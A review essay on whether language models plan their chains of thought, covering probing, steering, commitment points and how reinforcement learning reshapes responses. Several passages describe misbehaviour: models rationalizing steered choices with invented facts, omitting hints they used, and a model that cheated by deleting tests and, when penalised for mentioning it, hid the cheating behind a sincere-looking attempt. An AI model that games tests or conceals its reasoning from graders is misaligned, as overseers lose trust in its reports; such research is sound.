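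For a response like the one about the divisors of 360, the plan might be a method rather than a word. The model could represent "factorise, then multiply" before its first line without representing 24. Hanna and Ameisen's definition allows for planned concepts, so researchers could apply the same test by removing the representation of the method before the first line and checking whether the model solves the problem differently. Such a representation is harder to find than "rabbit" because no single token marks when the plan succeeds. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing backward from a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a broader action, such as refusing a request, but they note that few researchers have tried this.

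## Does the written reasoning decide the answer or follow it?

Written reasoning can either decide the answer or follow it, depending on the question. When a model could have answered at once, its hidden states often indicate the answer before the reasoning begins, and most of the text that follows doesn't change it. On harder questions, the model reaches the answer only as it writes out the steps, and changing the steps changes the answer. Even then, models often keep writing long after their answer has stopped changing.

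### Three ways to find out

Researchers can apply probes at many points in a chain of thought to see when the final answer becomes predictable. Unlike a probe at the end of the prompt, these probes may just detect an answer that the model has already written down. Researchers therefore need to compare the probes' predictions with what a reader could predict from the text so far.

Researchers can also cut the reasoning short. They delete everything after a certain point, add the marker that ends the chain of thought and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the model's answer. Doing this at many points reveals the commitment point, after which the answer no longer changes. But a forced answer is only the model's best guess at that moment, and the model might have reached a different one if it had continued.

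Finally, researchers can rewrite a step of the reasoning. If the answer changes, it depends on the text. They can also steer the hidden states toward a different decision, let the model reason, and see whether the new reasoning contradicts that decision or rationalizes it.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Some chatbots can call outside software tools, such as a weather service, and have to decide when to do so. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, make this choice before they start to reason about it. Using two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL, they trained probes to predict from a single hidden state whether the model would call a tool.

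Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes could already predict whether the model would call a tool. Their AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case with a tool call than to a random case without one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

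The predictions became noticeably worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to almost perfect by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty. The information may also have still been present at other token positions, since each probe read only one.

The choice is also easy to predict, because it has only two outcomes and the prompt lists the available tools. In BFCL, the cases that call for no tool are requests that the listed tools don't fit, so a probe could succeed by detecting that mismatch rather than a decision.

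To test whether the information affects the model's choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the hidden states that preceded tool calls and subtracted the average for cases without a tool call. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. They report that this steering reversed 7% to 79% of choices, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the results at the strongest setting, with each figure based on 100 requests.

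| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none of the choices, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

The reasoning often justified the new choice. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available function set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it wrote that the function only adjusts the volume but that the user might want that, then set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in reasoning and gave the same classification for 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53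 of these, the reasoning included invented facts or intentions that supported the call, and in the other five it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it.

Steering the model away from tools more often produced long, hesitant reasoning. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model normally searched for one. Under steering, it wrote nearly three times as much reasoning, including about whether the city's name needed a state, and asked the user for more information.

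Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode a choice before they deliberate in text. The probes are better evidence for this than the steering. As in the experiments on reasoning length, the steering vector was active throughout the response, so it could have changed the choice by changing the reasoning.

One result suggests that the written reasoning at least partly decides the answer. When Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, the strongest steering reversed 18% to 29% of its choices, compared with 26% to 62% when it reasoned. If the reasoning merely followed a decision already made, removing it should not make that decision harder to change. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a longer response also gives the steering vector more tokens to act on.

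### Other early answers

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran similar experiments on five non-reasoning chat models. The models wrote a short chain of thought and then answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Probes at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on questions about whether a social action is acceptable, and one nearly as high on questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism. The AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where the written steps tended to help the models most.

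Steering again changed many answers. Sometimes the model made up a premise to fit its new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In other cases it stated the facts correctly and then gave an answer that contradicted them. But in a random sample of 200 altered responses, the language model that judged them put 108 in a third category, in which the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them.

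When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiments on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the probes did well only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even there. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning. But gpt-oss-20b has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique. Steering may therefore have had little effect because the technique didn't suit the model.

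Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a question that models tend to get wrong. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car must be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses and driving in only 10. Reasoning helped very little. It seemed to help more in a first run, but only because a 1,024-token limit cut off some responses before they reached an answer.

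Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Just before the recommendation, the oracle's reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. Those 15 included five of the six responses that recommended driving. Jo suggests that "walk" is the model's default answer and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it.

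Jo presents the oracle results as preliminary, and they cover only one question and one model. They also depended heavily on how the oracle's question was worded. When the oracle read hidden states from the recommendation itself, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 if asked what answer the model would give. Despite the paper's title, the readings don't show that the model settled on an answer before reasoning. At the start of the response, the oracle found "walk" in only 6 of the 16 responses that ended with that answer, and the increase from there to the recommendation was not statistically significant.

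### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) used much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. They compared results on a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, with results on GPQA-Diamond, the harder part of GPQA. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final choice among four options in three ways: using a probe, making the model answer immediately, and asking another language model, which they call a monitor, whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

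Probes that read one hidden state at a time did little better than chance. The successful ones combined information from all the tokens so far and learned which to weight most heavily.

On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were already accurate at the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved as the text grew. Boppana and colleagues calculated the average difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement, where zero means that they improved equally fast. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the two benchmarks was less clear in that model.

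Difficulty also depends on the model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output began near chance on MMLU, and probes could predict its answers well only in the second half of its reasoning. Probes could predict R1's own answers well almost immediately.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. When R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although a probe had put its confidence above 90% from the start. In 215 of 522 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

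"Performative" may be too strong a word. A person who is 90% sure of an answer still has a good reason to check it, and checking sometimes changes the answer. On one Python question, the probe gave 90% confidence to an answer that was correct only for an older version. R1 then wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. When the probe's confidence was highest, neither the probe nor the forced answer could have distinguished this response from one in which checking changed nothing.

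Changes of direction in the text tended to reflect real uncertainty. Steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation made up 2% of all steps in the consistently confident responses and 4.5% in the others. But these steps did not reliably come just before or after a change in the probe's prediction.

If much of the text is unnecessary, software should be able to stop the reasoning early. Taking the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95% saved 68% of R1's reasoning tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy. The paper's figures for the saving on GPQA-Diamond range from 30% to 50%.

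### Where the answer settles

On problems that do require reasoning, the answer often becomes stable well before the end. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains of thought after every sentence and forced an answer each time. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence i, the improvement from that sentence is

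Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest improvement. In 3,119 responses from gpt-oss-20b, that improvement was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually accounted for most of the model's shift from uncertainty to its final answer. On average, Gemma reached its boundary after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

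Before the boundary, models often tried other answers. On one set of mathematics problems, responses from gpt-oss-20b that included at least one such guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. When the model attempted the same problem again, it tended to make the same wrong guesses. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model chooses an answer at the start and uses the whole chain of thought to defend it.

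After the boundary, the model often expressed doubt or rechecked the result, but its answer stayed the same. To compare the two parts, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the later text, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and kept the earlier text unchanged, it stayed the same in 95%. Changing half the numbers lowered these figures to 27% and 72%.

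Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later reasoning has little or no effect on the answer. This is true only when the model's own text is left alone, because introducing errors into the later part changed more than a quarter of the answers. The model still reads that part, but normally nothing in it changes the answer. Scalena and colleagues also caution that the later reasoning may have uses they did not measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing for a follow-up question.

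Scalena and colleagues found that the type of model affected the boundary more than task difficulty did, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty. The choice of questions probably explains the difference. Scalena and colleagues excluded every response in which the model could have answered correctly without reasoning, and those are the cases in which Boppana and colleagues found the answer at the very start.

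### Sudden jumps and gradual averages

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, found a process that looks more gradual. They cut the reasoning of three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models into tenths and made the model answer after each one. On GPQA-Diamond, the models' accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with all of it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, it rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the reasoning.

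A curve of average accuracy can't show how any one response developed. If ten responses switch suddenly from the wrong answer to the right one, each at a different point, the average still rises steadily.

Averaging doesn't explain everything, though. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed individual decisions in a simple grid game where gpt-oss-20b has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each turn, the model reasons and then moves left, right, up or down. Its preferred move changed six times per decision on average before settling, and these changes gradually became less frequent. The model typically committed to a move 49% of the way through its reasoning, within the range that Scalena and colleagues found for the same model.

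In the 753 decisions for which Okcu and colleagues could identify an explicit announcement of the move, the model's preference had nearly always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. This preference strengthened in much the same way when they counted only the text before the model first seriously mentioned any move, so the model was not just repeating something it had written.

A model that settles on an answer early can get stuck on a wrong one. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) applied the same kind of test to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The paper reports that in about a third of the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint and stayed with it. In the rest, it settled on the wrong option later.

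### When changing the text changes the answer

A model may be influenced by its written reasoning even when it could answer without it. Cox and colleagues showed this by replacing correct chains of thought from their chat models. On questions about anachronisms, substituting an ellipsis changed at most 14% of the models' answers, so the models evidently didn't need the reasoning. Substituting a version with a small mistake that implied the opposite answer changed between 52% and 78% of them.

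Ballon and colleagues tested whether reasoning models depend on what their reasoning says or only benefit from having more text. They replaced each model's reasoning with text of the same length and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy without any reasoning.

| Text supplied before the forced answer | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
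| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

The benefit therefore comes mainly from the content and order of the steps. Reasoning can also do harm. On GPQA-Diamond, between 7% and 11% of answers were right without reasoning and wrong after it.

Okcu and colleagues swapped reasoning in a similar way in their grid game. They showed the model one position with the beginning of its reasoning about another, where it had chosen a different move. When they forced a choice, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally chosen for the position shown.

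Adding a single sentence could change the model's choice of move. When the sentence stated that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched in every case where its probability for the move it would otherwise have made was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice less than 10% of the time.

In this model, Okcu and colleagues could change the decision far more reliably through the words of the reasoning than through any of the hidden states they tried. Steering the hidden states toward a particular move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all the hidden states for up to the last 12 reasoning tokens worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The researchers point out that other interventions might have worked better.

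These tests probably overstate how much the written reasoning determines the answer, because the model had to answer immediately, with no chance to notice the mistake. Ballon and colleagues measured how much further reasoning helps. They gave stronger models the first fifth of a weaker model's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond questions where the weaker model's forced answer was wrong. The stronger models were right 21% to 34% of the time when they had to answer immediately, and 43% to 68% of the time when they could continue reasoning.

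### Plans written in the text

Forced answers are particularly poor at detecting planning. A sentence such as "Let me try converting this to decimal" may determine the next hundred sentences but hardly affect the model's immediate guess, because it contains no result.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this problem by letting the model finish. They used a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from R1, and chose ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect response. At every sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote that sentence afresh. From the second group, they used only those in which the new sentence had a clearly different meaning. The importance of the original sentence S is

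importance = KL(final answers without S, final answers with S)

Bogdan and colleagues measured a sentence's importance by how much it changed the model's final answer. By this measure, sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked, mattered more than sentences that recalled a fact or carried out a calculation. When they instead forced the model to answer partway through the same responses, calculations appeared to matter most.

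One of their problems shows how the two measures can differ. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, and the model's reasoning began with that answer. But the first 6 needs only three (110), so the correct answer is 19. Suppose the model then proposed to convert the number to decimal and count from there. If forced to answer at once, it would probably still say 20. If allowed to continue, it would usually do the conversion and reach 19. The forced-answer method would attribute the change from 20 to 19 to the calculation, although the model was almost certain to perform it once it had written the proposal.

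Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences, even from positions much later in the text. Most of these sentences stated plans, expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen others. When the researchers instead prevented later tokens from attending to a given sentence, the effects correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average).

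This is good evidence that reasoning models can follow plans they have written down, although it comes from only 20 responses to problems of intermediate difficulty for the model. It doesn't show a latent plan. If the hidden states had fixed the method before the model wrote the planning sentence, replacing that sentence should have made little difference, because the model would probably have returned to the same method. The large effect suggests that the choice of method was still open and that writing it down helped to settle it.

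### Answers supplied by the prompt

In planted-hint studies, researchers put an answer or a misleading cue in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. According to Jo, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) found that such cues could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reasoning models mentioned a hint they had used. Jo gives a rate of 25% to 39%, and Cox and colleagues give less than 20%.

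*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) defines a model's reasoning as "motivated" if the model gives the hinted answer and would have given a different one without the hint. These cases are clear examples of reasoning built toward an answer that was available beforehand, although that answer again came from the prompt and not from the model.

### An early answer is not a planned text

Suppose a model is asked how many numbers divide 360, settles on 24 by the third line of its reasoning, and then writes twenty more lines. If we cut those lines and made the model answer immediately, it would still answer 24, so the later lines don't decide the answer. But this result wouldn't show how the model came to write them, because it would be the same under several explanations. The model might check its work out of habit and choose each check only when it gets there. It might select steps because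 they lead back to 24, or it might have planned all twenty lines in advance.

An answer that settles midway through the reasoning may not have guided the steps before it. On a competition problem, the commitment point may be the sentence where the model finishes the calculation. In that case, the earlier steps produced the answer rather than working toward one the model had already chosen.

The false facts the model invented under steering come closest to showing that an answer can shape the reasoning. "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" is a false step that suits the conclusion, much as the words before a rhyme can suit the rhyme. Steering changed both the answer and the steps leading to it, as the test for a latent plan requires. When the model instead stated correct facts and drew the opposite conclusion, only the answer changed, so there was no backward planning.

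Even the invented premises have a simpler explanation. Cox and colleagues think their vectors represent general ideas such as "implausible" rather than a particular answer, and they applied them at every token of the response. A model constantly pushed toward "plausible" could write a favourable premise and later a favourable verdict without representing the verdict while writing the premise.

As with reasoning length, a more direct test would be to steer the model only before its first reasoning token. If the model had been working toward an answer, steering should change its conclusion, and a reader who saw only the reasoning steps should be able to predict that conclusion. None of the steering experiments on tool calls, yes-or-no questions or the grid game included this test.

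## How much of a response does reinforcement learning reshape?

Reinforcement learning can change a whole response by changing only a small share of the choices in it. At most points in a chain of thought, a model would write much the same next token before and after training. Where the two versions differ, a single word can change everything after it. Comparing the text can't show whether training also makes models plan further ahead in their hidden states.

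### What earns the score

Training scores the whole response, but the score usually depends only on the end of it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement for mathematics, in which only an exactly correct final answer earns the reward. For programming, the score depends on whether the model's code passes a set of tests. Some developers also reward the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, but none of these checks assesses the reasoning itself.

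Developers could have another model grade the reasoning too, but if the grader penalises certain thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the reinforcement learning guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026 say that automated graders should not be able to see the chain of thought. However, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had access to it during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, so the reasoning text could have affected the score directly.

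### A minority of tokens

GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, but training doesn't change them all equally. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured how uncertain a model is about each token, using entropy:

H = − Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token the model could write next. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely and no others are possible. Qwen3-8B wrote more than a million tokens on competition problems. About half had entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.67. The uncertain tokens were often words that set a direction, such as "suppose", "however" and "wait". The near-certain ones tended to finish a word or a formula.

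Wang and colleagues then trained models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, updating only on the most uncertain fifth of tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 70.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6% after training on all tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model also did better with the restricted updates, and the 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. Training only on the other four-fifths of tokens worked much worse.

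This fits the policy gradient, which barely changes the probabilities of tokens that are already near certain. But it doesn't show that the other tokens stayed the same, because all predictions depend on the same weights, so an update at one position can change the predictions at others.

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team studied responses from trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. At each position, they compared the trained model's next-token probabilities with those of the base model after the same text. More than 83% of positions showed almost no difference with DAPO, and over 98% with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. Fine-tuning on example responses changed far more positions. On average, the differences were largest at the start of the response, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again at the end, where it formats the answer and stops.

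The researchers tested whether these differences account for the improvement by letting one model write and substituting the other model's token wherever the two disagreed strongly. The table shows the results on the 2024 AIME. The token counts are averages per response and exclude cases where both models chose the same token.

| Training recipe | Model that wrote most of the text | Tokens replaced | Accuracy without replacements | Accuracy with replacements |
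|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

With SimpleRL, replacing about 40 tokens was enough to bring the base model up to the trained model's accuracy, and replacing about 30 was enough to undo the training. The two models could still differ in many respects, because the trained model had to read the text at every step to choose which tokens to replace and what to put there, so each replacement drew on whatever it had learned. The gains built up gradually as the researchers allowed more replacements. A few early ones helped, but a good opening alone did not bring the base model up to the trained model's accuracy.

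The base model might well have made most of the new choices itself. Where the two models differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. However, DAPO sometimes changed tokens the base model was confident about, not just those where it was uncertain.

In the divisors example, training might make "factorise" more likely than "list" near the beginning. After "360 =", the models before and after training would probably write the same factors. A solution that factorises and one that lists could differ in almost every word, even though training had changed only one choice.

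### New solutions or more reliable ones

If a trained model mostly chooses among options that its base model already favoured, it may not solve anything that the base model couldn't. Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

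1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, average accuracy rises from 3.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than base models with one attempt, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. This held for mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Base models also gave fairly high probabilities to solutions trained models wrote, although this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes existing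 solutions more likely and does not add new ones.

A base model given hundreds of attempts could reach some right answers by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level questions. For 24 of them, at least one attempt used sound reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that luck matters more than this suggests. It confirms that Qwen2.5-32B catches up with its DAPO-trained version on ordinary pass@k. But it reports that flawed reasoning inflated the base model's score, and that the trained model still scored highly when an attempt counted only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. On Minerva, however, the trained model showed no improvement.

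Other replies accept that training can narrow the range of problems a model solves but deny that it must. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes an early stage in which the model exploits what already works and a later stage in which prolonged training can add solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Training only on the hardest group of problems, those with no successes in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's level. Training on problems with higher success rates could lower it.

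A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds on average once in 500 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of failing all 256. Since a language model normally gives every response some probability, however small, a "new" solution is one that was previously too rare to turn up. Even if Yue and colleagues are right, a model that used to find a solution once in 50 attempts and now finds it nearly every time has changed how it approaches the problem.

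### Learning when to use a skill

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They automatically sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories, each with a different function in the reasoning. For each category, they trained a steering vector that pushed the base model toward what the reasoning model would write. The base model then wrote the response. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, they used the reasoning model's hidden state to select a category and steered the base model with that category's vector.

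Across four models trained with reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed an average of about 76% of the accuracy gap while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For example, on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. On harder problems from MATH, the same hybrid closed only 50% to 60% of the gap. The method worked much less well for models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, closing essentially none of the gap in the two smallest and about 15% to 20% in the larger ones.

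Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas imitation gives it new ones. Timing and choice mattered, since steering with a random category closed only 20% to 28% of the gap in the two models they tested. But the reasoning model still processed every token and selected each step, and the vectors were trained on its output. The hybrid therefore had much more help than a base model that is only told when to reason.

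Most of the models in Sheng and colleagues' study of reasoning length had learned from R1's output, so what they represent about their own responses may come from the text they imitated rather than from a reward on responses they wrote themselves.

### Why training can favour longer answers

Reasoning models often write longer responses as reinforcement learning goes on. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen, using a version of parity. The prompt is a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product, which is −1 if the list contains an odd number of −1s, and 1 otherwise.

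The training text contains short demonstrations, which give only the answer, and long ones, which give the running product after each number. For the list −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, the short demonstration is −1 and the long one is −1, −1, 1, −1, −1.

The long demonstrations are easy to learn from because each step only multiplies the previous result by one more number, while the short ones are very hard to learn from because partial work on parity doesn't help predict the answer. A small transformer could in principle compute the product of 50 numbers in one step, but learning to do so would take an impractical number of examples.

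Suppose a quarter of the demonstrations are long. After next-token training, the model writes a long, correct response about a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses the answer in one token. If the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, the model is right in the 25% of cases where it writes a long response and in half of the other 75%, for a total of 62.5%.

If the software always takes the most probable token, however, accuracy falls to chance. The most probable first token is the first number in the list, since every long response starts with it, as do half of the short ones. After that token, the probability of continuing is 0.25 / 0.625, or 0.4, and the probability of stopping is 0.6, so the model stops. Continuing becomes more likely than stopping only when more than a third of the demonstrations are long, and the transformers in the experiments had roughly the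 same threshold.

Reinforcement learning changes this mixture. Of every eight responses, two are long and correct, three are short and correct by luck, and three are short and wrong. In the simplest version, the model trains only on its own correct responses. That leaves two long and three short responses, so the share of long responses rises from 25% to 40%. This is already above one third, so a model that always takes the most probable token now writes out the whole calculation and reaches the correct answer.

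If p is the share of long responses in one round, the share in the next is

2p / (1 + p)

The odds of a long response double each round. Even if only 5% of the demonstrations were long, four rounds would be enough to pass the threshold.

In the experiments with lists of 50 numbers, GRPO rewarded only the final answer and quickly raised accuracy from chance to 100%. The model's responses grew from 1 token to 50. Next-token training alone still failed after about ten million sequences. If the researchers switched to reinforcement learning too early, the responses could become longer without becoming correct.

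Tsilivis and colleagues proved their results only for a simpler, linear model, but Llama 3.2 3B behaved similarly on GSM8K. When only 5% of its training examples included a worked solution, reinforcement learning rapidly brought it to the accuracy of a model that had seen worked solutions throughout training.

In the parity task, reinforcement learning changes the length and accuracy of the whole response by changing a single choice, whether to stop after the first token. If the model continues, it writes the rest as it learned to from the long demonstrations. It doesn't have to represent the final answer or the length of the response when it makes that choice.

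### Text that outlives its use

Outcome reward can also leave in place text that does nothing, because a decisive calculation and an irrelevant remark in the same correct response get the same credit. The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of what reasoning models write is left over from training in this way.

Training makes a remark more likely when it appears in successful responses and less likely when it appears in failed ones. If the remark has no influence on the result, these effects cancel on average. But training uses a limited number of responses, so a useless phrase can still become more common by chance. Even perfect cancellation wouldn't remove a phrase like "Let me think about this carefully" if the model tended to write it before training, because the reward is for the final answer.

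The same applies to steps that were once useful. Early in training, a model may need to write down an intermediate result, so training reinforces the habit. Later, the model may learn to work out that result in a single pass through its layers. It can still keep writing the result down, because doing so does no harm.

The post's main evidence is an experiment by Andy Arditi. A model learned to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants, and could follow the rule without mentioning it in its reasoning. After training, it followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it reasoned first. When it had to answer immediately, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation.

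The model could therefore usually apply the rule without its written reasoning. The post calls the loss of accuracy small, but errors rose from 0.5% to at least 18.7%. It attributes the added errors to the unfamiliar format, whose effect the experiment did not test separately.

In a related experiment, Arditi and colleagues measured how often the model mentioned the attribute that the rule depended on. The model came to mention it more often if using it had correlated with correct answers before training, and less often if using it had correlated with wrong ones. This supports the idea that early correlations with reward affect what a model writes, although it doesn't show that the resulting text is useless.

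The post offers a conjecture about an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by deleting the tests. When OpenAI rewarded only the outcome, the chain of thought was short and openly described the cheating. When training also penalised the model for mentioning the cheating, the model wrote what looked like a long, sincere attempt at the problem and then cheated anyway. The author suggests that the attempt was left over from a stage when the model still tried to solve the problem honestly, but is unsure and proposes checking how the chains of thought changed during training.

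One commenter objected that useless text would mostly disappear if developers penalised length, and the author agreed that it probably would. The idea also applies less well to hard problems, where the model can't do all the work in one pass. The idea could explain why models keep checking an answer after it has stopped changing, although some of those checks catch errors.

### Does training make models plan further ahead?

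Hanna and Ameisen hypothesise that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on models to plan, because they have to continue from their own mistakes. This is reasonable, but rewarding only the outcome may create little of that pressure. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalise a grammatical error like "a accountant" in the chain of thought. A reasoning model that starts badly can also write "wait" and try another approach, so it has less need to plan ahead than a model that must answer directly.

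The parity experiments give some support to this doubt, because reinforcement learning led the model to write out its calculation rather than do all of it internally. In the loan experiment, the model learned to apply a rule without writing it down, which is some evidence against the doubt. However, applying a rule to the prompt is different from choosing a later word or step and writing toward it.

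None of the comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning tested whether the trained model represents a later step sooner than its base model does. *Sparse but Critical* compared next-token probabilities, Yue and colleagues counted solved problems, and Venhoff and colleagues measured accuracy under steering. Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in both a base model and its tuned version, but they studied instruction tuning and short programs.

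Researchers could directly compare a model before and after reinforcement learning by giving both versions the same prompt and partial response, since otherwise each might be planning a different text. They could then suppress features for a later step and measure how early in the response this changes both that step and the words leading up to it. If reinforcement learning lengthens latent plans, suppression should have these effects at earlier positions in the trained version.

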